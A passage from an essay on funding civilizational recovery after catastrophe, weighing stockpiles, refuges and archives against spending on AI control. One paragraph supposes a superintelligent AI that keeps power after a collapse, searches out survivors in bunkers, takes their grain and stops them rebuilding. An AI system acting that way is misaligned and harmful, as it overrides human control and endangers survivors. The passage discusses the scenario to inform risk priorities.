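Cooper would also conserve resources that several civilizations could use, for example by keeping phosphorus out of the ocean. More controversially, Cooper supports faster technological progress, arguing that it can be worth some additional risk of catastrophe if it shortens the time of perils. Anyone who thinks haste is the main danger with AI will draw the opposite conclusion.

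All of these measures receive little money or attention, so early efforts could be unusually effective. 80,000 Hours, which advises people on careers, says in *Civilisation resilience* that work on surviving and rebuilding after a catastrophe could be among the best ways to improve the long-term future. But it knows of fewer high-impact openings in this area than on its top-priority problems, and it cites Rodriguez's finding that recovery is relatively likely.

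Much of this preparation would be useless against AI systems that still held power after the collapse. Luke Muehlhauser, whom Beckstead quotes, thinks bunkers and stockpiles would bring enough people through a nuclear war, a pandemic or a supervolcano to preserve the species. But a superintelligence could search for the people in the bunkers, take their grain, and stop them from building a power station even if they had instructions. If half of all AI-caused collapses left such a system in control, preparation that improved survivors' chances only in the other half would, on average, improve them half as much across all AI-caused collapses.

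Stored grain, refuges and archives can serve as partial insurance for a funder who expects most AI disasters to leave no AI system in control. A funder who expects a takeover has to spend the money earlier, on keeping AI systems under human control.
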